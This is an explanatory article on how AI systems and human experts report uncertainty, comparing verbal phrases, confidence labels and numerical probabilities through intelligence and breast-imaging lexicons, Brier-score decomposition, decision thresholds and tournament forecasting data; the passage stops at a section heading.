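# Calibrated numbers and confidence labels in high-stakes AI reports

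## How confidence is reported in words, labels and numbers

Experts often have to report claims they are not sure of, such as that a shadow on a mammogram is cancer or that one state is about to attack another. They can tell the reader how likely a claim is in several ways. A probability phrase, such as "likely" or "cannot be excluded", conveys likelihood without a number. A confidence label is one of a small, fixed set of ordered categories, such as low, moderate and high confidence. Numerical confidence is a stated probability, such as 82%. AI systems that read scans or assess threats can produce any of these, so their designers have to choose which to use. US intelligence officers had begun arguing over the same choice by the early 1950s.

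On 3 February 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara their evaluation of a CIA plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success" and gave no percentage. Brigadier General David Gray, who drafted the report, later said that the Chiefs had put the odds at roughly three in ten and that he had meant "fair" as a warning, like a grade of C. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) collects other people's interpretations. McNamara recalled understanding that the Chiefs thought success was unlikely. The Marine Corps commandant, David Shoup, thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission". President Kennedy believed that the Chiefs had endorsed it, and after the Bay of Pigs landing failed, he wondered why nobody had warned him.

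The 30% figure is based on what Gray told the historian Peter Wyden about fifteen years later. The word "fair" was one possible source of confusion, and the distinction between initial and ultimate success was another. The Joint Chiefs gave a "favorable assessment" of the chances of initial military success, but said ultimate success would depend on a popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. They were judging an earlier version of the plan, with a landing near the town of Trinidad. A reader who confused the two outcomes could come away encouraged without misreading "fair". A percentage would have helped Kennedy only if the Chiefs had also made clear which outcome it described.

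Still, the phrase is ambiguous by itself. The forecasting company Good Judgment tells people at its workshops the same story and asks what probability "a fair chance" conveys. According to *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, the answers in one group ran from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, double Gray's figure.

### Phrases with and without a fixed meaning

"A fair chance" is a free probability phrase, meaning that the writer chooses the words and no document defines them. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes the same difficulty with an estimate from March 1951, ten years before the Cuban plan. The CIA's Board of National Estimates had called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board, what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack,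 which jolted the official, who had read the phrase as much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent's remedy was a lexicon, an official list that gave each permitted phrase a meaning. He and a colleague, Max Foster, first attached odds to eleven phrases. They gave that up because the evidence did not justify such fine distinctions and readers would not have inferred them from the words. The second version had five phrases: "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even" 50%, give or take 10; "probably not" 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" 7%, give or take 5. No phrase covered the range between 12% and 20%.

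US intelligence analysts must choose their likelihood terms from one of two parallel sets on a seven-step scale. The scale is set out in *ICD 203*, a directive on analytic standards from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The January 2015 edition replaced one from 2007. The percentages below follow a secondary transcription, *C009 — ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026).

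| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |

The "almost certain" band spans 4 percentage points, while "likely" spans 25, so an analyst who puts the probability of an event at 56% and one who puts it at 79% both write "likely". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues) found that rounding real forecasts to such bands made them less accurate.

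Radiologists' lexicon for breast imaging, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), goes further by tying each category to an action. The American College of Radiology released the current edition, v2025, in December 2025. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) confirm in *BI-RADS v2025* that the overall structure of the categories did not change from the previous edition. The ranges come from the College's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025).

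| Category | Likelihood of cancer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4 Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 4A Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 4B Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Tissue diagnosis |
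| 4C High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 5 Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Tissue diagnosis |

Two further categories, 0 for an incomplete examination and 6 for biopsy-proven cancer, carry no likelihood. The digits are category codes, not percentages.

The most important boundary for the patient is a 2% likelihood of cancer, above which the recommendation changes from monitoring to biopsy. The recommendation is the same at every higher likelihood, so a category as wide as "suspicious" is enough to guide that decision, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to know how worried to be. US regulations require only that a mammography report contain the words of the overall category, according to the American College of Radiology's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a 2024 text written for the previous edition. A report that met only this minimum could leave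 a woman's doctor with the word "suspicious" and a range from just over 2% to just under 95%.

The subcategories narrow that range and can be checked against outcomes. The v2025 edition extends 4A, 4B and 4C to magnetic resonance imaging. Minichetti and colleagues give the cancer rates that earlier studies had found among the lesions in each: 2.5% to 14.2% for 4A, 21.4% to 41.2% for 4B and 77.2% to 83.3% for 4C. They call these rates consistent with the thresholds. The rates do rise from 4A to 4C, but the top figure for 4A exceeds that category's 10% ceiling.

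Numbers need no lexicon, but they can still be hard to interpret. In April 2011 President Obama asked his advisers for the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director said about 60%, and teams told to argue the sceptical side went as low as 30% or 40%. Obama reportedly said that the debate had brought "not more certainty but more confusion". In a 2018 podcast that Friedman quotes, James Clapper, who was director of national intelligence during the debate, called such percentages "not particularly meaningful" because they were subjective judgements anyway. The percentages avoided the ambiguity of "a fair chance", but the advisers had no way to tell whose number deserved belief or why the numbers differed.

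### Probability and the quality of the evidence

A probability doesn't convey evidence quality, which is how good the basis for the probability is. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, nearly everyone would put the chance that a fair coin lands heads at 50% and would hold that estimate with high confidence. If the coin may be bent in an unknown direction, the best estimate for the first toss is still 50%, but its basis is poor, and ten tosses could change it a lot. A reader deciding whether to act now or gather more information needs to know both the probability and the evidence quality.

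Kent's essay contains an early version of the distinction. He wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible" for important events whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never to strengthen it with "serious" or "distinct". Readers would then know that "possible" meant the evidence for any odds was missing, whereas "unlikely" meant the odds were low.

Confidence labels are supposed to describe the evidence, but intelligence reports have used them inconsistently. The National Intelligence University counts the October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction among those that used confidence language without explaining it. The 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to state a level of confidence and explain the basis for it. Under the present version, they should note the causes of uncertainty, such as gaps in knowledge or the age and amount of the information, and identify indicators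 that would change that uncertainty. Analysts outside government follow the same scheme. The Center for Internet Security's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* sets out one vocabulary for likelihood and another for confidence in its cyber-threat reports.

In practice, reports often mix up likelihood and confidence. The US intelligence agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included a list of fourteen likelihood terms, but Friedman and colleagues point out that its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in the judgement that President Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The NSA may have thought the claim less probable, or equally probable but supported by thinner sources. Friedman and colleagues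 presume that high confidence implies a higher likelihood here, but they allow that the agencies may have meant the words "we assess" to convey the probability, which would make it even vaguer. A "high confidence" label from an AI system is ambiguous in the same way. It might mean that the finding is 95% likely to be real, or that the image was sharp and the case a familiar type.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

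A probability stated as a number can be scored once the outcome is known. Suppose three AI systems each assess the same ten security alerts, and investigators later establish that five were real attacks.

| Alerts | Outcome | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Attack | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | Attack | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | False alarm | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 7–10 | False alarm | 20% | 50% | 10% |
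| Brier score | | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| AUROC | | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. System A is calibrated because four of the five alerts it rated 80% were attacks, as was one of the five it rated 20%. Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate true claims from false ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false alarm, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

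The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. System A was 0.2 away from the outcome on eight alerts and 0.8 away on two, so its Brier score was (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. If it had rounded its answers to 100% or 0%, its AUROC would have stayed at 0.80, but its Brier score would have worsened to 0.20 because a confident mistake adds heavily to the score.

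System B gives every alert a 50% probability, which is the base rate (the overall share of alerts that are attacks). It is therefore calibrated, but nobody could use it to decide which alert to open first. System C ranks every attack above every false alarm, but its probabilities are badly calibrated. It gives attacks 20% and false alarms 10%, so a security team that isolates a machine whenever the probability passes 30% would isolate none and miss all five attacks. Its Brier score is worse than System B's. System C is still easier to repair, because anyone with a record of outcomes could learn which of its two numbers means an attack. Relabelling can't fix System B because it gives every alert the same number.

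Ten cases are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to test a system's calibration. If a perfectly calibrated system rates five alerts at 80%, the chance that exactly four prove correct is only about 41%. An evaluator therefore needs many scored cases before a gap between stated and observed rates is strong evidence of poor calibration.

### Poets, mathematicians and their successors

Kent called his opponents inside the CIA "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The mathematicians still meant to write their estimates in words, but wanted the words to stand for agreed odds. The poets held that someone writing about speculative matters can convey only a general sense of them, and one complained that Kent was using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". Kent could not answer their argument that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers,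 and that a word carefully chosen to mean 75% is wasted on them. "I realize the truth in the above; I am not reconciled; I deplore it," he wrote. According to an introduction to the republished essay, his efforts at quantification "did not prevail".

Some later writers want reports to state the odds as numbers. Friedman asks for point estimates instead of ranges and criticises the official lexicons, according to Heard's (2019) review of *War and Chance*. ODNI and the American College of Radiology favour standard lexicons. In intelligence work, the usual defence of words is that numbers claim too much. The National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that precise numerical ratings would imply more rigour than it intended, and Mark Lowenthal asked in a widely used textbook what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. Scoring forecasts can answer Lowenthal's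 question. If events that forecasters rate at 70% happen no more often than events they rate at 60%, using one word for both loses no information. Friedman and colleagues take a middle position and recommend adding quantitative estimates to verbal ones. Others would replace the confidence statement with either a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate such as 90%, or abstention, in which the system declines to answer and passes the case to a person.

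## What a category can lose in theory

A reader who gets a category instead of a probability can lose accuracy in two ways. The category may merge claims whose probabilities differ, and the reader may read the category as the wrong probability. The Brier score can be split algebraically into these two losses and the uncertainty that no wording can remove.

### Three parts of the reader's error

Suppose an AI system gives every claim a calibrated probability *p*, but its report shows only a category *B*, such as "very likely", which the system chooses based only on *p*. The reader translates the category into a number *r*. Let *Y* be the outcome, again 1 or 0. E[ ] stands for an average over claims, Var for a variance, and a vertical bar for "given", so E[*p*|*B*] is the average probability of the claims in category *B*.

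Start with the claims that share one value of *p*. A fraction *p* of them are true, and on those the reader's squared error is (1 − *r*)². On the rest it is *r*². The average is:

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

Now average (*r* − *p*)² over all the claims in one category. The reader uses the same *r* for each of them, while *p* varies around the category's average. The result is the variance of *p* within the category plus the squared gap between *r* and that average. Averaging over all categories gives the reader's expected Brier score:

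E[(*r* − *Y*)²] = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p*|*B*)] + E[(E[*p*|*B*] − *r*)²]

The term E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is the unavoidable uncertainty, which readers would face even if they knew *p*. E[Var(*p*|*B*)] is the coarsening loss, which remains even if the reader knows the category's true average. The last term is the loss from decoding error.

A system might put half its claims at 82% and half at 94%. The ODNI scale labels all of them "very likely". Their average is 88%, and each claim lies 6 percentage points from it, so the coarsening loss is 0.06² = 0.0036. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% is 18 points below the average, which adds a loss of 0.18² = 0.0324.

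| What the reader has | Unavoidable uncertainty | Coarsening loss | Decoding error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers, 82% or 94% | 0.1020 | 0 | 0 | 0.1020 |
| "Very likely", taken as 88% | 0.1020 | 0.0036 | 0 | 0.1056 |
| "Very likely", taken as 70% | 0.1020 | 0.0036 | 0.0324 | 0.1380 |

In this example, the misreading causes nine times as much loss as the merging. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes from decades of earlier research that readers disagree about such phrases, and this disagreement causes loss even when readers are right on average. If half of them took "very likely" as 78% and half as 98%, their average would be 88%, but each would be 10 points off and lose 0.01. A printed number can also cause loss, because a reader who distrusts "82%" may mentally lower it.

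The formula is a special case of a general result. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves the same three-way split for every proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which an honest probability earns the best expected score. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) shows that sorting a classifier's scores into bins adds a loss equal to the variance of the calibrated scores inside each bin, which is the coarsening loss under another name.

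An ordinary calibration check can't detect this loss, just as it couldn't detect the problem with System B rating every alert 50% in the security-alert example. An auditor who found that 88% of "very likely" claims came true couldn't tell from that figure whether the label had been used for both an 82% claim and a 94% claim.

"Unavoidable" means unavoidable for someone who knows only *p*. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux imagine a calibrated classifier that assigns a 60% cancer risk to a group of people, though everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another do. Different cases are merged under the same number, just as they would be under a label, and more decimal places wouldn't help. Only a system that used more of the evidence could separate them.

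### When the number itself is wrong

Everything so far assumes that *p* is calibrated. If a system assigns 95% to claims of which only 75% are true, a reader who believes that figure loses (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.04. That is more than the combined loss of 0.036 from coarsening and misreading in the example above.

A number beats a label only if it is close enough to calibrated, and how close depends on how well readers understand the label. By the same arithmetic, with claims at 82% and 94%, numbers that are 6 points off for each group lose 0.0036, the same as a label whose average the reader knows. Numbers that are 19 points off lose about as much as a label that the reader takes to mean 70%.

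Rounding a miscalibrated number can make it better or worse. A stated 95% is on the border between two ODNI bands. If the writer chooses "very likely" and the reader takes the band's midpoint, 87.5%, the loss falls from 0.04 to about 0.016. If the writer chooses "almost certain", with a midpoint of 97%, the loss rises to about 0.048.

### The loss measured as information

Mutual information can measure how much information about the outcome a category removes. Unlike the Brier score, it doesn't depend on what the reader does with the category. I(*Y*;*p*) is the average fall in uncertainty about the outcome *Y*, in bits, from learning *p*, and I(*Y*;*B*) is the average fall from learning only the category *B*.

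Because the system computes *B* from *p*, anyone who has *p* can work out *B*. Learning both is no more informative than learning *p*, so I(*Y*;*p*) equals what *B* reveals plus whatever *p* adds once *B* is known:

I(*Y*;*p*) − I(*Y*;*B*) = I(*Y*;*p*|*B*) ≥ 0

The quantity on the right can't be negative, because extra knowledge never increases average uncertainty. It is zero only if all the claims in each category have the same probability, so that the categories just rename the numbers.

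In the example every claim gets the same label, so readers can't tell from it which claims are safer. A reader who knows only the 88% average has 0.5294 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, while one who also knows whether the claim stands at 82% or 94% has an average of 0.5038 bits. The label therefore loses 0.0256 bits per claim, or about 5% of the uncertainty. Under the logarithmic score, a reader who takes the label to mean 70% instead of 88% loses another 0.132 bits. This decoding error is still the larger loss, but by a factor of five, compared with nine under the Brier score.

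### Fewer and wider bins

Friedman and colleagues compare several ways of dividing the probability scale. Verbs such as "we assess" indicate only that a statement is more likely true than not, which amounts to two bins. In their comparison, low, moderate and high confidence count as three bins, and standard likelihood phrases count as seven.

If probabilities are spread evenly over a bin of width *w*, the coarsening loss is their average squared distance from the middle of the bin, which is *w*²/12. The loss is largest, at *w*²/4, when half the claims lie at each edge, because every claim is then *w*/2 from the average.

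| Equal bins | Width | Loss if evenly spread | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.0208 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.0093 | 0.0278 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.0017 | 0.0051 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.000008 | 0.000025 |

When probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the unavoidable part of the Brier score is 1/6, or about 0.167. Sorting the probabilities into two equal bins worsens the score by 12.5%, three bins by 5.6% and seven by 1%. Halving the width of the bins cuts the loss to a quarter, so the first few bins bring most of the benefit. By this measure, seven categories that readers understood perfectly would be almost as good as percentages.

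The real ODNI bands are unequal in width. If probabilities were spread evenly between 1% and 99%, the bands would lose about 0.0033, roughly double the loss from seven equal bins over the same range. The ODNI bands would do better than equal bins only if many claims fell in the narrow bands at the extremes.

Clustering can reduce the loss as well as increase it. If nearly all the claims in each band share one probability, the loss is almost zero. For the "very likely" band, which is 15 points wide, the loss can range from zero to 0.0056. Claims spread evenly across the band give a loss of 0.0019. The example's loss is higher, at 0.0036, because its claims cluster near the two ends.

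Clustering also makes a band's official midpoint misleading. If every "very likely" claim had a probability of 81%, the coarsening loss would be zero, but a reader who trusted the 87.5% midpoint would lose 0.0042 through decoding error. Friedman and colleagues used midpoints when they rounded real forecasts, then repeated the analysis with the average forecast in each bin and reached the same conclusions. A lexicon could avoid the problem by publishing the observed frequency for each phrase along with its permitted range.

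### From probabilities to decisions

A small loss in the Brier score can do more harm than a large one to someone who has to act. The harm depends on the decision threshold, which follows from how bad each of the two possible errors would be.

Let *a* be the extra cost of acting when the claim is false, and *b* the extra cost of failing to act when it is true. Acting has an expected extra cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and not acting has one of *pb*. Acting is better when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, which means when

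*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply this rule to a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the harm, measured as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness, at 95 for an undetected cancer, 15 for a detected one and 5 for unneeded surgery on a benign tumour. Missing a cancer therefore adds 80 to the harm, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. Choosing the cut-off that misclassifies the fewest patients implicitly treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unneeded operation. In their data that cut-off was 31%, and it caught 88% of the cancers, whereas the 6% cut-off caught 98%.

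Suppose a hospital wants to know when it can skip a confirmatory test on an AI system's findings. The test costs 1 unit and always catches a false finding. Acting on a false finding without the test costs 10 units. If a finding has probability *p* of being true, skipping the test is better when 10(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* is above 90%.

| Expected cost per finding | Finding at 82% | Finding at 94% | Average |
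|---|---|---|---|
| Always skip the test | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Always run the test | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Use the number to decide | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A doctor who sees the numbers tests a finding at 82% and skips the test at 94%, at an average cost of 0.8. A doctor who sees only "very likely" and correctly takes it as 88% tests every finding, at an average cost of 1.0. Coarsening therefore raises the average cost by a quarter, even though it added very little to the Brier score.

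Decoding error can have the opposite effect. The doctor who hears "very likely" as 70% also tests everything and does no worse than the one who hears 88%, even though the Brier score is 0.0324 worse. But a doctor who hears it as 95%, an error of only 7 points, crosses the threshold and skips every test, which raises the average loss to 1.2.

If a category's edge lies exactly on the threshold, the category loses nothing for that decision. All its claims are on the same side, so they all call for the same action. Had the scale divided "very likely" at 90%, the hospital would have got the full benefit of the numbers from two labels. A category that straddles the threshold can be costly, especially if its average is close to the threshold. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give an upper limit on the cost of merging cases:

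½(*a* + *b*) × (√(*V* + *d*²) − *d*)

Here *V* is the variance of the probabilities in the group and *d* is the distance from their average to the threshold. In the hospital's case *a* + *b* is 10, *V* is 0.0036 and *d* is 0.02, so the limit is about 0.216 per finding. The actual loss of 0.2 is close to the largest possible for a category with this average and variance. The limit shrinks as the average moves away from the threshold, although the coarsening loss stays the same.

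Perez-Lebel and colleagues also derive the loss from miscalibration, which is zero unless the wrong number changes the decision. If a finding is stated at 99% but the true figure is 94%, the hospital loses nothing, because skipping the test is right either way. But if the stated figure is 95% and the true one is 75%, the doctor skips a test that was needed. The expected loss is then 2.5 instead of 1, an increase of 1.5, which is more than seven times the loss from using the label. A hospital that can't rule out errors of that size has good reason to prefer the label, or to test everything until someone has checked the numbers.

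### Rare and severe risks

Low bands cause the most trouble when the harm is severe. Risks of 1 in 25 and 1 in 10,000 differ by a factor of 400 but are only about 4 percentage points apart, so one low band can include both. The lowest ODNI band officially covers 1% to 5%, and the scale has no term for anything rarer. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts to the scale, they put forecasts of 0% in that band too.

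Suppose a security team can spend 1 unit per alert on a precaution that fully prevents an attack costing 1,000 units. The precaution is worth taking when the risk of attack exceeds 1 in 1,000. Out of every 100 alerts labelled "almost no chance", one carries a risk of 1 in 25 and the other 99 carry a risk of 1 in 10,000. The average risk is about 1 in 2,000, so a team that knew only the label and its true average would take no precautions. Its expected loss on the one serious alert would be 40 units, which a 1-unit precaution would have prevented.

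With the numbers, the team protects against that alert alone, and its average loss per alert is 0.11 units, versus 0.50 with the label. Replacing the numbers with the label worsens the Brier score by only 0.000016, so an evaluator comparing the formats by Brier score would see no practical difference. If half of all alerts were serious, the team would protect against every alert, and nearly half of those precautions would be wasted.

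More low categories would help if they were spaced by ratio instead of in equal steps. If 0% to 5% is divided into five equal parts, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 101 still share a category, even though they fall on opposite sides of the team's threshold. Steps at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 would work better. But such small probabilities are hard to estimate, and a printed "0.01%" is useful only if someone has evidence for it.

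### When labels could do better

The derivation above compares a label with a calibrated number, but real systems produce noisy numbers. Suppose the system prints 82% or 94% but puts a quarter of the claims in the wrong group. A reader who believes the printed number is then off by 12 points a quarter of the time and loses 0.25 × 0.12² = 0.0036. A reader who takes a label to mean 88% is off by 6 points every time and loses the same amount, 0.06² = 0.0036. If the system misplaced more than a quarter of the claims, the reader would lose less with the label.

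Recalibration does better than either. At this error rate, 91% of the claims marked 94% are true, as are 85% of those marked 82%. Printing 91% and 85% instead reduces the loss to 0.0027. In general, replacing each stated number with the observed frequency for that number gives the best expected score of any rule that uses only the stated number, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado explain. Rounding is such a rule, so it can at best match the ideal correction. Friedman and colleagues consider the suggestion that vague categories might offset experts' overconfidence, but ideal recalibration would do at least as well for the same reason.

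But the ideal correction requires the true frequencies, which an evaluator has to estimate from past cases. In the example, splitting the claims into 91% and 85% improves the expected score by 0.0009 over a single 88%. Estimating two frequencies instead of one adds an error of about 0.104 divided by the number of scored cases. With fewer than about 115 cases, this error is larger than the improvement, so the single category is expected to do better.

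*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) studies this trade-off for a method that sorts scores into bins with equal numbers of cases and replaces each score with the outcome frequency observed in its bin. More bins preserve more distinctions but leave fewer cases from which to estimate each frequency. In its analysis, the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of cases, so an evaluator needs eight times as many cases to justify doubling the bins. The method in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) fits a smooth curve before binning, which allows more bins for the same calibration error.

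*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) makes the strongest formal argument for categories. It shows that a method whose outputs vary continuously can't guarantee calibration without assumptions about the data, even with unlimited data. This rules out common methods that pass scores through a fitted curve, while binning can meet the guarantee. Intuitively, a continuous score may never repeat, so there is no group of cases with the same score in which anyone could check how often the outcome occurs.

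Both results favour a limited set of outputs, but the outputs needn't be words, so neither result is a reason to prefer "very likely" to "88%". A system with ten bins can print "88%" for one of them and avoid the decoding error. A hundred whole percentages are also a limited set.

Wide categories can also hide faults. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that binning can only reduce the measured calibration error, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A system could get the example backwards, stating 94% for the claims at 82% and 82% for the claims at 94%. Its numbers would lose 0.0144, four times as much as the label, so readers would be better off with "very likely". But the label's 88% average would look perfectly calibrated, so a developer who saw only labels would not find the mistake.

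If everyone who reads a report faces the same decision, with the same harms and benefits, a label whose boundary falls at their threshold for acting loses nothing they need for that decision. It can also prevent errors in interpretation, since a radiologist's colleague who knows that BI-RADS category 4 calls for a biopsy doesn't have to turn "suspicious" into a number. Wynants and colleagues, who otherwise argue for continuous risks, accept that risk groups tied to recommendations are useful in emergency medicine, where staff have little time to deliberate.

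This argument weakens when costs differ. If the confirmatory test cost 2 units instead of 1, the hospital's threshold would be 80%, and "very likely" would be a perfect label because its band starts there. The same label would therefore suit one hospital perfectly but raise another's costs by a quarter. Patients' values differ too. Wynants and colleagues get their 6% threshold by treating one detected ovarian cancer as worth 16 unnecessary operations, but they suggest that a more risk-averse person might set it as low as 1%. A woman with a 3% risk would want surgery if her threshold were 1%, but not if it were 6%.

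Thresholds also change. In 2013 American heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and a later guideline from the US Preventive Services Task Force raised it. Readers can compare a stored probability with a new threshold, but they may have to return to the original case to update a stored label. *CATWAY* (2026) describes a system that keeps probabilities separate from thresholds. A language model estimates the probability that an instruction to a robot is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The operator sets a penalty for each mistake, and the system then executes the instruction, asks a question or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected penalty. The operator can change the penalties without changing the model's probabilities.

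**Evidence quality.** The information result applies only when the system computes the label from *p*. A label that describes the evidence isn't computed from *p*, so it can add information that *p* doesn't contain.

A doctor who sees only that two findings are both at 82% can't tell which patient to rescan. Suppose the first finding rests on a sharp image, and another scan wouldn't change its probability. The second rests on a blurred image, and another scan would move its probability to 70% or 94% with equal chance. The hospital orders a confirmatory test for findings below 90%, so without a rescan both patients would get one. Rescanning the second patient has an even chance of making that test unnecessary, which would save 0.4 units. The rescan is therefore worth up to 0.2 units for the second patient and nothing for the first.

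Evidence quality may also show that *p* needs correcting. If findings marked 82% came true 94% of the time on sharp images and 70% of the time on blurred ones, the number would be calibrated overall but wrong for each kind of image. Leaving out image quality would then add a loss of 0.0144, four times the coarsening loss in the main example. It would be better to include image quality when calculating the probability and print 94% or 70%. A separate label would still help the doctor see how far a new scan might move that number.

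## Expert judgements scored against outcomes

How much accuracy is lost in practice by using a label instead of a number depends on how finely experts can judge probabilities. Researchers can measure the loss by collecting numerical judgements, rounding them to a lexicon's categories and scoring both versions once they know the outcomes.

### Rounding the forecasts of a tournament

The largest test of this kind uses 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics. One question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. Friedman and colleagues took the forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Participants entered percentages and could revise them until the question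 closed. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and it gave a random subset an hour of online training on topics such as base rates. At the end of each year, it named the top 2% of performers "superforecasters".

For each question, Friedman and colleagues computed a group's average Brier score from the original percentages. They then rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its category, rescored them and recorded the percentage change. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. If the group's score rose from 0.160 to 0.200, the loss on that question was 25%. The researchers treated the 380 questions as independent observations because forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

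The table gives the mean loss across questions, with the median in brackets. Three categories stand for low, moderate and high confidence, and two stand for verbs such as "we assess".

| | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Trained groups | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Brier score | 0.153 (0.121) | 0.189 (0.162) | 0.136 (0.100) | 0.093 (0.032) |
| Loss with ICD 203 terms | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
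| Loss with seven equal categories | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Loss with three categories | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Loss with two categories | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Forecasters as a whole lost less than 1% in accuracy with the official intelligence terms. Friedman and colleagues stress that the loss was consistent enough to be statistically significant in every group, and that small improvements add up over many reports. But a defender of the official terms could fairly cite the same figure in support of them. The case against confidence labels is much stronger, because a report that uses "high confidence" to express a likelihood loses far more accuracy than one that uses "very likely".

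The results for untrained individuals are close to the theoretical losses for evenly spread probabilities, which are 12.5% with two categories, 5.6% with three and 1% with seven. Superforecasters lost much more, and their losses also depended on where the category boundaries lay. They lost 40.4% on average with seven equal categories, compared with 6.1% with the seven ICD 203 bands. The ICD 203 bands are narrow at the ends of the scale, where many forecasts lay, and 19% of all the forecasts in the tournament were exactly 0% or 100%. Rounding to the ICD 203 bands moves a forecast of 100% by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 7 for seven equal categories.

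The 562% figure does not mean that rounding raised the superforecasters' average Brier score by 562%. Their mean score was 0.093, so a rise of that size would take it to about 0.62. Rounding to two categories turns every forecast into 25% or 75%, and the worst possible score for such a forecast is 0.75², or about 0.56.

The 562% is an average of the percentage changes on individual questions, so questions with tiny original scores dominate it. Suppose a group is nearly sure of the right answer to one question and scores 0.005. Rounding its forecast to two categories raises the score to 0.0625, an increase of 1,150%. On a harder question, the score rises from 0.250 to 0.260, an increase of 4%. The two increases average 577%, but the group's average score worsens by only 26%, from about 0.128 to 0.161. The medians are less sensitive to such questions, and they still show a large loss for superforecasters,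 whose score more than doubled on at least half the questions when two categories replaced their numbers.

### Which forecasts and which forecasters

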